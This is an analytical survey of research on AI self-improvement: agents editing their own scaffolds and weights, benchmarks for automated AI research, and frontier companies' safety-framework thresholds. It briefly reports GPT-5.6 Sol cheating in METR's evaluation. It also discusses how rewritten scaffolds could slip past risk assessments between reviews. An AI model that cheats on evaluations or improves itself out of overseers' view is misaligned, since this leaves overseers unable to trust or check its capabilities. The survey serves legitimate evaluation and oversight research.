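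They scored each patch by the share of tests it passed and tracked the best score so far. Over three revisions, Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, while Haiku's fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033.

Because the scaffold never changed in these runs, they can show whether returns diminish as an agent keeps revising its answers, but not whether they diminish as it keeps rewriting its scaffold.

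Even for revision, the authors don't treat the decline as proof of a ceiling. Each task already solved adds zero to the average gain, and the remaining tasks are harder, which could explain much of the decline. The program also stopped each run as soon as the patch passed, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done. By the last revision, only 49 of 275 Sonnet runs could still improve, down from 113. If these runs are typical, the average gain among runs that could still improve fell by a little more than half, while the published average fell by four fifths.

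The experiment also shows how easily an evaluator can mislead. The researchers wrote a scoring program, and its first version rejected 23 of 50 patches that they knew to be correct. After repairing it, they rebuilt the task set from tasks it could handle, which are probably easier than the benchmark as a whole.

Their second source is 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools show a similar decline. Each commit changed about 14% less code than the one before in the human sessions, and about 23% less in the AI sessions. People usually write most of a feature first and polish it afterwards, which could explain the pattern without a ceiling. The amount of code changed is also a poor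 measure of how much the program improved.

One comparison tested a prediction specific to the theory, that if a stronger model can reach more, more of what it writes should survive to the end of a session. Sessions with Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had the same survival ratio, about 0.55, although developers may have given Opus harder work. The authors conclude that current practice levels off for reasons they can't identify. They propose an experiment that would vary the scaffold around one fixed model, but they haven't run it.

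### Whether the ceiling is low enough to matter

Every physical system has some limit, so the height of the limit matters more than its existence. In principle, a model with outside tools, unlimited memory and enough time may have an extremely high one. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a short fixed table of rules and a tape that can be as long as necessary, and some Turing machines can run any program. A language model that reliably followed simple instructions and could read and write files could serve as the rule table. Its weights would then limit how fast and how reliably the agent computes, but not what it can compute.

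An agent can also use tools to do things its model can't. If the model plays chess badly, the agent can install a chess engine. It could even train a second model and call it as a tool. The original model's weights would stay the same, but it would be rather misleading to describe the whole system as having "frozen weights".

In practice, mistakes seriously limit a model's ability to complete long jobs. A model that makes one uncorrected mistake per 1,000 steps completes a 1,000-step job about 37% of the time and a 10,000-step job almost never. A scaffold can reduce these mistakes by running each step three times and taking the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, the error rate per step falls to about three in a million, and the agent completes 97% of the 10,000-step jobs.

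But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents, five for each combination of model and feedback, and found that more than half failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. A majority vote gets those tasks wrong however many times the agents vote. There was at least one task that none of the 30 solved. All the agents used Anthropic models and similar prompts, so models from different companies might make more varied mistakes.

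The same paper argues that choosing the best of several agents' answers can't beat the best result that any one of them could produce. This is true of a single result, but not of the share of tasks solved. If one agent can solve only the first half of a test and another only the second half, a checker that always picks the right answer gets a perfect score. In *HELIX* (2026), which develops a model together with a collection of scaffolds, one scaffold solved 52 of 100 programming tasks and the whole collection solved 79, though some of the difference may come from having more attempts.

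Results from scaffold editing are mixed. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite the written plan that assigns roles to several agents and specifies what they tell each other. AI judges compared the results on 30 machine-learning research tasks. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the new plan beat the same model at its maximum reasoning effort on 20 of the 30 tasks. However, the gains levelled off after two to four rounds, and Sonnet 4.6 didn't consistently match the stronger Opus 4.7, which had no such plan. In this study, newer weights improved results more than rewriting the plan did, though the rewriting changed only text and added no tools.

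Tan and colleagues found more room for improvement when they let six leading models edit their own scaffolds, with each model proposing and judging its own changes. All six gained between 5.6 and 9.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or roughly five to eight of its 89 tasks. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had started at 83.4% and 84.5%, so even scaffolds that were already good had kept these models from doing as well as they could.

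A loop that stops improving has therefore not necessarily reached the frozen-weight ceiling. A better scaffold may exist that the improver can't find.

### The best scaffold and the best one a model can find

In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) measured how much depends on the improver, the model that improves a written guide for doing tasks. The same model or a different one then follows the guide. Researchers usually prescribe the improvement process in detail, including which failures to study, how large an edit may be and when to stop. Xue and Yang fixed the goal, budget, data and evaluator, and let the improver decide everything else.

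With GPT-5.5 as the improver, the self-designed process won 12 of 14 comparisons against two prescribed processes, SkillOpt and GEPA, tied one, and lost one by 0.21 points. In half of the test settings, GPT-5.5 also followed the guide, so it was improving its own scaffold. On LiveMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, this raised its score from 38.7% to 68.5%. When GPT-5.5 had to rewrite the guide once without trying any tasks, its score fell from 38.7% to 34.7%, so its gains depended on seeing the results of its attempts.

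The result reversed with weaker improvers. In the table, the small model Qwen3.5-4B always does the tasks, and only the improver changes. SearchQA is a set of questions to answer from search results.

| Task and starting score | Process | Improver: Qwen3.5-4B | Improver: Qwen3.5-27B | Improver: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath, 30.6% | Designed by the improver | No valid action | 49.2% | 65.3% |
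| LiveMath, 30.6% | SkillOpt | 55.6% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| SearchQA, 66.9% | Designed by the improver | No valid action | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| SearchQA, 66.9% | SkillOpt | 65.8% | 71.6% | 72.2% |

Each score comes from a single run, and LiveMath has only 124 questions, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. STOP showed a similar overall pattern, improving with GPT-4 and getting worse with weaker models.

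Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite this reversal as support for their theory that rewriting a scaffold improves results only up to a limit set by the frozen model. But because the same model did the tasks in every column, the table can't show where that limit is, except that it is at least 65.3% on LiveMath.

Qwen3.5-4B reached 55.6% on LiveMath with a guide it had improved itself, and it needed a process designed by people to do so. The same weights reached 65.3% with a guide from GPT-5.5, so the model's own guide left it at least 9.7 points below what it could achieve. Self-bootstrapping is limited by the scaffolds a model can find for itself, which may perform much worse than the best possible scaffold.

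### How scaffold gains could reach the weights

A loop that has stalled could continue if its work also changed the model's weights. The new model might have a higher performance limit and be better at making improvements. Researchers have tried several ways of changing the weights like this.

One approach is for the model to write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. A training program updates a copy of the model on the list, and the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model then learns to write better lists from the ones that led to better answers. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own lists worked better than ones written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

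On visual puzzles, SEAL's model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had learned to make them. However, the test had only eight puzzles, all selected to be solvable.

SEAL comes close to recursive improvement, because the model gets better at producing material for its next update. But *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model controls only the data and a few settings, and the method of updating the weights stays fixed. The model also tends to forget earlier passages after many successive updates. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) further reduces the need for human material by having a model invent its own tasks and running code to get the answers. Training on these tasks roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fresh exam.

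Another approach improves the scaffold and the weights in the same loop. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the scaffold of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. When the gains stall, it switches to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a small set of added weights to make successful attempts more likely.

| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold edits | Best after weight updates too |
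|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a program for a graphics processor (microseconds; lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues take this as evidence that training supplies knowledge that no scaffold edit can. The cell-data result only weakly supports that claim, because the improvement came from two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones. An engineer could have put the same instruction in the prompt, so the scaffold search had not reached the best result it could have. In the legal task, training rewarded the model for its results on the test cases themselves, so the 70.1% isn't a held-out score. The result for the graphics-processor program is more convincing, because the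 final version was about 12 times as fast as the best one from scaffold editing.

The improver in SIA never learns, whereas *JoMoHa* (2026) trains a model both to do tasks and to write scaffolds. In its headline comparison, the joint system scored 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training only the weights and 80.5% for improving only the scaffold. With the scaffold writer frozen, the score was 90.5%, so most of the advantage over training only the weights seems to depend on the improver getting better too.

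Better scaffolds can also produce better records for training the next model. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* had this purpose, but its experiment improved the scaffolds without training a model on the results. *HELIX* notes that the best scaffold for customers may not be the best one for producing training data. A scaffold that often fails can still be useful for training if it solves tasks that the others can't, or if its failures are informative.

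A model might even edit its weights directly. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to mathematics problems, access to its own weights and a limited number of test runs. Many of its answers had run out of space before reaching a conclusion, often because the model repeated itself. In one session, the model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction *u* along which they differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two weight matrices of an early layer:

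W → W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

This raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. A later, simpler edit, which added 0.5 to one setting in many layers, raised it by 6.6 points. Neither change involved training.

The method is striking, but the gain is narrower than it sounds. The larger edit helped at least partly by letting more answers finish within the limit, which doesn't show that the model can solve harder problems. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions that led to the 6.6-point result. Every session started from the original weights, so no edited model has yet edited itself again. Smaller models did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter version submitted one that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

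The remaining approach is to make training faster without changing its content. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta and reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads, with development time cut from weeks to hours.

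All of these approaches still depend on people, though for different things.

| Work | What people still supply |
|---|---|
| Zweiger and colleagues | Passages, questions and puzzles; the training tools and the loop that runs them |
| Hebbar and colleagues | The task, the scoring program and the training infrastructure |
| *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* | The tasks and judging criteria, and any later training |
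| Fan and colleagues | Graded problems, tools for reading and editing the weights, and the final check |
| AlphaEvolve | The program to speed up, a way to score it, and the whole Gemini training run |

They also differ greatly in how long a round takes. The most successful weight-editing sessions took a few hours on a single graphics processor. A faster training program has an effect only once a company has trained the next model, which can take months. In the meantime, a loop that edits scaffolds could run hundreds of rounds and use up the edits it can find. The pace of the combined process would then depend mostly on how often companies train new models.

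## How the threshold claim could be tested

Self-editing could be a threshold in four different senses, and each leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

| Claim | Prediction | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can improve its own scaffold | The edited agent beats the original on tasks it has never seen | Run both on hidden tasks with the same budget per task | The gain appears only on tasks used in the search |
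| Its edits beat human ones at equal cost | Its scaffold scores higher than one that engineers produce | Give the system and several engineers the same starting scaffold and budget | The engineers do as well or better |
| The edited system is a better improver | Later generations improve a given agent more than earlier ones do | Have each generation improve copies of one starting agent | Later generations do no better than the first |
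| The process continues without people | Scores on outside tasks keep rising after the original tests stop being informative | Run two copies and let people help only one | The unassisted copy stalls while the other keeps improving |

No finite run can show that a process will continue forever, but a system that continued past its first set of tests without help would do what no published system has done.

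Agents have done fairly well on unseen tasks, as long as the tasks resemble the ones they practised on. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three systems could improve scaffolds on six text-based games without changing the model. The table shows how many of the 18 combinations of system and game improved.

| Test | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| Tasks the agent had already met | 10 of 18 |
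| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A different game that needs another skill | 5 of 8 (one system only) |

In the test on familiar tasks, the baseline is the agent just before it first encountered the task. By then it had often already improved, so the result is less odd than it looks.

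Xu and colleagues divide each gain by the gap between the old score and a reference score. This accounts for strong agents having less room to improve, but it magnifies small changes when the old score is near the reference. In a farming game, one agent's score fell from 1.105 to 1.080, which counts as a loss of 34%.

The study also has some evidence on whether improvers get better. None of the 915 changes that survived the main runs altered an improver, although one system was allowed to rewrite its own. In a separate experiment on a combat game, the researchers explicitly allowed such changes. The score rose from 0.751 to 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed. The fixed improver achieved about four fifths of the gain. The rest could be luck, because there is only one score for each version.

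### The scaffold ladder

In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed an experiment on how far a scaffold can extend what a fixed model can do. The same model would work in four scaffolds, each with more abilities than the last:

1. It has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can also write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would attempt the same tasks and complete every round, even after its patch passes, unlike in the researchers' earlier revision runs.

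The researchers would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* attempts, known as pass@k. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task, and a search tool raises this to 30%. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% without the tool and 97% with it, so the tool seems to bring new tasks within reach. But with 50 attempts, the agent without the tool gets to 92%, so it could usually have solved the task without the tool if given enough attempts. The comparison therefore needs a large number of attempts, *k*.

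Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues predict that gains will shrink and pass@k will level off in each of the first three scaffolds, but at a higher level whenever a new ability extends the agent's reach. Only the agent that keeps its own tools could show a level that rises again during a run. Two results would refute the hypothesis:

- Pass@k is the same in all four scaffolds, so the added abilities don't extend the agent's reach.
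- Gains shrink in every scaffold in the way they do for human programmers, whatever the agent can reach. Ordinary editing would then be enough to explain the slowdown.

Nobody seems to have published a run of the full experiment by early December 2026. The closest results compare ready-made scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three fuller scaffolds with mini-swe-agent, using four models. No model had a higher single-attempt success rate in a fuller scaffold, and five of the twelve comparisons showed a clearly lower rate. By contrast, *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, found that the scaffold mattered. Every model in its scaffold comparison solved the most tasks in Claude Code.

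These results provide little evidence about the ladder, because even the simplest scaffold in these studies, mini-swe-agent, is already near the top. It gives the model a command line, which is enough to run tests, search code and write scripts. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) varies the tools more systematically, but it also starts from a command line.

The same issue could spoil the ladder itself. A test is a program, so an agent that can write and run its own tests could write one that searches the code. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit they have no principled way to separate ordinary reasoning from making a new tool. Researchers would probably have to limit the second agent to tests that already exist.

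Even a clear success would show only that a fixed model can do more with better scaffolds, not that an agent gets better at building scaffolds.

### Benchmarks that measure part of the claim

*Auto-Enhance* (Brown, Labib and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to measure how well one agent improves another. A "top-level" agent edits a "reference" agent and is scored on how much the reference agent's results improve on an existing benchmark, such as SWE-bench.

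In their first example, an agent running GPT-4o rewrote the prompt for a small model that sorted research abstracts into two categories. Two simple human-written prompts gave accuracies of 0% and 24%, and two from the agent gave 40% and 44%. All four are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so much of the gain may have come from getting the small model to answer in a usable form. The researchers also told the agent which function to change and which script to run.

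In a later workshop paper, Brown and colleagues reported that agents could fix non-trivial bugs in scaffolds and make other systems more resistant to prompt injection, in which malicious text tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. Auto-Enhance measures this skill at only one point in time, because the top-level agent never changes. Testing successive generations of an agent in that role would show whether the skill grows.

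Scale AI built a similar framework called VeRO. Siegel (2026) reports in *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* that 105 runs produced gains on tasks where success depended on tools and workflow, but not on tasks where it depended on the model's reasoning. A test that uses only one kind of task could therefore be very misleading about scaffold editing in general.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to AI research. An agent gets one of ten research codebases and has four hours on one graphics processor to improve the algorithm that trains or modifies a model. It can check its ideas with an approximate score that takes little compute. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and grade the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent can't access. They run the original code the same way for comparison.

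A score of 0 means that the resulting model is useless, 0.1 that it matches the original algorithm's, and 1 that it is perfect. Above 0.1, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the gap between the original result and perfection that the agent closed)

The share of the gap closed depends on the scale. One task is to remove weights from a language model while keeping its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, and its perfect value is 1. A fall from 53.4 to 16.2 closes 71% of the gap to 1 on a linear scale, but only 30% on a logarithmic scale. Chi and colleagues use the logarithmic scale because it matches their other measures of prediction.

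Six combinations of model and scaffold, at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model. These scores understate how well the agents did, because no model can predict ordinary text perfectly.

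Chi and colleagues also classified the changes. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only practical settings, such as how long training lasts, and their scores averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, and their scores averaged 0.226. More reasoning effort raised the share of this second kind from 8% to 64%. Stronger systems also attempted it more often, so the changes themselves may not explain the whole difference in scores.

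AI4AI-Bench has no human competitors, so it can't show whether agents beat engineers. It also stops after one generation. An agent may find a better training algorithm, but the benchmark doesn't include using that algorithm to train the agent's successor and giving the successor the same test.

In June 2026, Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, proposed four criteria for what they call recursive self-design:

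- It is possible to inspect and modify the system.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes.
- Results on an outside task influence which changes survive.
- Surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

Li and colleagues judge that the Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four criteria, while STOP and Gödel Agent meet some of them only partly. The criteria are a useful check that a loop exists, but they don't require the improver to get better. The imaginary agent that wrote ten edits per round and never became a better editor would pass. AIDE²'s main run, in which the improver never changed, would pass too. Li and colleagues also describe a small experiment of their own, but they haven't reported any results.

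In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the seed agent wrote all the edits. Evolved agents may therefore be more careful editors. But the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where evolved agents wrote the edits, so the choice of which agent to edit must matter too.

### Using each generation as an improver

A stronger test would take successive generations from one self-improvement run and have each improve the same starting agent. The imp@k test that Zhang and colleagues used on hyperagents and the exchange of improvers in AIDE² do part of this, but neither covered several successive generations from the same run.

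The starting agent should do a kind of task that none of the generations has worked on. Otherwise a later generation could copy its own scaffold into the starting agent, and the gain would come from inherited scaffolding rather than skill at editing. The starting agent also has to work reasonably well already, or one fix to its answer format could produce most of the gain.

Each run should have the same budget for proposing and testing edits. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that the comparison should also count the cost of discovering the better improver. Suppose the third generation cost $2,000 to produce, and each test run costs $500. Giving the first generation $500 as well shows which is the better improver, while giving it $2,500 shows whether the third was worth producing for a single use.

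The tasks that decide the result should be hidden and new. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a study of groups of agents that train on their own interactions, warns that selection by noisy scores can approve a generation that only matches the previous one. It therefore confirms each new generation on tasks that no earlier round has used, and compares the two generations on each task.

The test should also compare the self-improving agent with two baselines. In the first, engineers improve the same starting agent for the same total cost, including their pay. Sunehag also recommends counting human and machine work separately, because one can fall while the other rises. The second baseline uses a simple running note like the one in *The RSI Tax*. *PAST-Bench* offers a template for this comparison, since it runs personal agents through matched tasks with their saved experience switched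 on and off.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the whole process, including the run that produces the generations. Testing one third-generation agent 50 times would measure that agent very accurately, but the agent might come from an unusually lucky run.

### An example with three generations

All the scores in this example are invented. A coding agent improves itself over three rounds, and researchers then have each generation improve a separate agent that analyses data. Each average score comes from five runs.

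| Improver | Points added to its own line's coding score | Average points added to the data-analysis agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 (the seed) | 10 | 8 |
| Generation 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Generation 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Engineers at equal cost | – | 10 |
| Running note | – | 5 |

The gain factor for the coding line is 7/10 = 0.70 and then 5/7 = 0.71. If it stayed at 0.7, the total gain would approach 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 points. On this evidence, the loop's gains are shrinking toward zero.

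By contrast, the data-analysis results, taken at face value, suggest that each generation was a better improver than the last. Every generation started from the same agent, so the ratios 10/8 = 1.25 and 11/10 = 1.10 don't reflect the remaining tasks getting harder. In the coding line, the difficulty of improving the scaffold seems to have grown faster than the agent's skill at improving it. If skill and difficulty multiply, the same skill would have gained only 0.70/1.25 = 0.56 times as much in the coding line's second round as in its first. This is a rough estimate, because an agent's editing skill may differ between coding and data analysis.

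So the example would show recursive improvement without acceleration, if the averages were exact.

### How noise can hide or imitate acceleration

Suppose the gain from the same improver has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. An average of five runs then has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points. The ratio of 1.25 has a standard error of about 0.27, so the true value could easily be below 1. Generation 3's lead over the engineers is also too small to distinguish from noise, but its lead over the running note is probably real.

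The formula for the ignition test, n = 8σ²/d², also applies here, where σ is the variation between runs and *d* is the difference in points. Detecting a 2-point difference between two generations takes 18 runs of each.

Acceleration is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three average gains, the quantity to measure is

(h₃ − h₂) − (h₂ − h₁) = h₃ − 2h₂ + h₁

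The middle average counts twice, which raises the required number of runs per generation to n = 24σ²/d². Detecting an acceleration of 2 points would therefore take 54 runs per generation, three times as many as detecting an improvement of the same size.

An error in the middle generation's average alone can also create a false pattern. Suppose the true gains rise steadily, from 8 to 10 to 12. If the middle average is 2 points too low, the results are 8, 8 and 12, and the system seems to take off. If it is 2 points too high, the results are 8, 12 and 12, and the system seems to stall.

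Three equally good improvers will appear in rising order by chance one time in six. If the noise is symmetric, the second step will be larger than the first in half of those cases. Researchers who tested a dozen self-improving systems that weren't getting better at improving should therefore expect about one to appear to accelerate.

Gains in points are also hard to compare when scores have a ceiling. Sunehag's framework suggests comparing the budget each improver needs to reach a given gain reliably, such as 5 points in 80% of runs. A later generation that needed half the budget would clearly be better, even if it eventually reached the same score as the earlier one. The results would still be noisy, and estimating an 80% success rate also takes many runs.

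### What the possible results would mean

Slowing gains are the most ambiguous result. The improver may have stopped getting better, the remaining tasks may be harder, or the scaffold may be close to the limit of what it can achieve with the model's weights frozen. Giving each version of the improver the same starting agent separates the first explanation from the other two. If engineers can still find large gains with the same model, that limit can't be the reason.

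| Observation | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Scores rise on the search tasks but not on hidden ones | The scaffold has adapted to its tests, and the agent hasn't improved in general |
| Hidden scores rise, but later generations improve the common agent no more than the seed does | Repeated improvement, but not recursive improvement |
| Later generations improve the common agent more at equal cost, in several independent lines | Recursive improvement over those generations |
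| Gains slow in the system's own line, but later generations still improve the common agent more | The improver is getting better, but the remaining tasks are harder or the ceiling is near |
| Gains slow in both places | The improver has probably stopped getting better |
| Gains slow, but engineers still find large ones with the same model | The loop has stalled below the frozen-weight ceiling |
| A running note does as well at equal cost | Learning from failures explains the gain, and editing code adds little |
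| The system beats several teams of engineers at equal total cost | Self-editing has passed the human threshold for this kind of work |
| Pass@k rises with each added ability on the scaffold ladder | Scaffolds extend what a fixed model can do |
| Gains stop until people write harder tests | The loop depends on people for its evaluator |
| Gains on outside tasks continue without help while the system replaces its own improver and tests | Self-bootstrapping, for as long as the run lasted |
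| Gains accelerate in one run out of three | None yet, because luck could easily explain it |

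## How AI companies define and measure self-improvement

AI companies watch for self-improvement because capabilities could advance faster than their safety measures if AI systems take over the work of building new models. Their thresholds therefore apply to AI research as a whole, and scaffold editing counts only to the extent that it contributes to that research.

### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

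The thresholds are part of voluntary safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take once its models reach a dangerous level of capability. The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
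| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Safeguards apply during development too, and OpenAI halts development until it has specified them |
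| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason | Ambitious security projects, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and outside review of risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection of the weights, and a safety review before large internal deployments as well as releases |

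In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, training compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves. Progress is then 9-fold a year, and twice that rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic compares against the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous.

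Anthropic's own commitments are weaker than its advice to the industry. It recommends that any developer at this threshold be able to argue that stolen model weights wouldn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a powerful state backed the thieves. But it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

Scaffold editing alone could in principle meet the thresholds based on what an agent can do. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold, though Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after more discussion. Replacing the whole research staff would be much harder.

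Scaffold editing fits the thresholds for the pace of progress less well. In Anthropic's example, better scaffolds would have to supply an extra factor of 9 every year. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than 9 times the training compute would, but a company can introduce it only once. Frozen weights may also limit how much later scaffolds can add. Scaffold editing seems more likely to reach these thresholds indirectly, by helping people train better models.

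In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below the High threshold for self-improvement. In June, METR (2026) had judged that the strongest of them, Sol, was below the Critical threshold. METR based this judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, because its own measurement was very uncertain. After discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

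A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI certifies itself. The system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. METR's work on Sol partly addresses this objection. The post also complains that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards it would need at the Critical level. This seems a more serious problem, because the company might have to define them while development is on hold and competitors are catching up.

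### Scaffolds that change between assessments

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that companies test their models with good scaffolds, but object that the companies schedule new assessments around training. If an agent rewrites its scaffold a month after the tests, the results may understate what it can do.

Anthropic's policy only partly covers changes to a model's scaffold. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has trained a new model. But AIDE² took eight days to improve a research agent, so 11 to 22 runs of that length would fit between two reports. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than every model it has already analysed. Read literally, the 30-day rule never applies to a model that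 Anthropic has already analysed, however much its scaffold has changed.

The doubling test avoids this gap because it measures the overall rate of progress. If self-editing scaffolds doubled that rate, the threshold would apply even if no single model had crossed it. Anthropic would first have to observe or predict the doubling, however. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, which might catch a dangerous scaffold edit much sooner.

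OpenAI's framework comes closer to a full answer because it covers agents as well as models, including significant agents used only internally, and major changes to how the company deploys an existing model. A rewritten scaffold could therefore require a new assessment even if the model had no further training. But someone would have to notice that the agent had become much more capable. That is difficult if the improvement comes from a thousand small edits like those that Hope, the public copy of Ouroboros, made in about six months.

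### Skill at research tasks

OpenAI has an internal set of tests called the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index. According to The Decoder, the tasks come from real AI research and include debugging research systems, tuning training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also gave Sol a fairly loose prompt and had it carry out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller model.

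This is impressive research, but it isn't evidence of recursive improvement. Luna is smaller than Sol, and the index doesn't show whether training Luna made Sol or its successors better at training models. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), an unrelated test with a similar name, also measures how well models do research on language models. It compares their results with published, human and frontier-model results.

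The clearest example in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) is a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't translate to real training runs.

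Anthropic also tested models' judgement at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and had another model judge whether their suggested next step was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

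*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with people more fairly. It divides research between a "Researcher", which designs experiments and interprets the results, and a "Coder", which writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill matter much less. Each Researcher, whether a model or a person, gets 40 hours on one GPU for each of eight AI research problems. The score to beat on each problem is the best result from a human expert. There were 24 experts, and at least two attempted each problem.

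The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

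The final scores have risen much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Both trends are possible because progress late in a run is often slow. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better may reach the same score in half the time. The choice of measure affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into one existing forecasting model, its estimated probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%.

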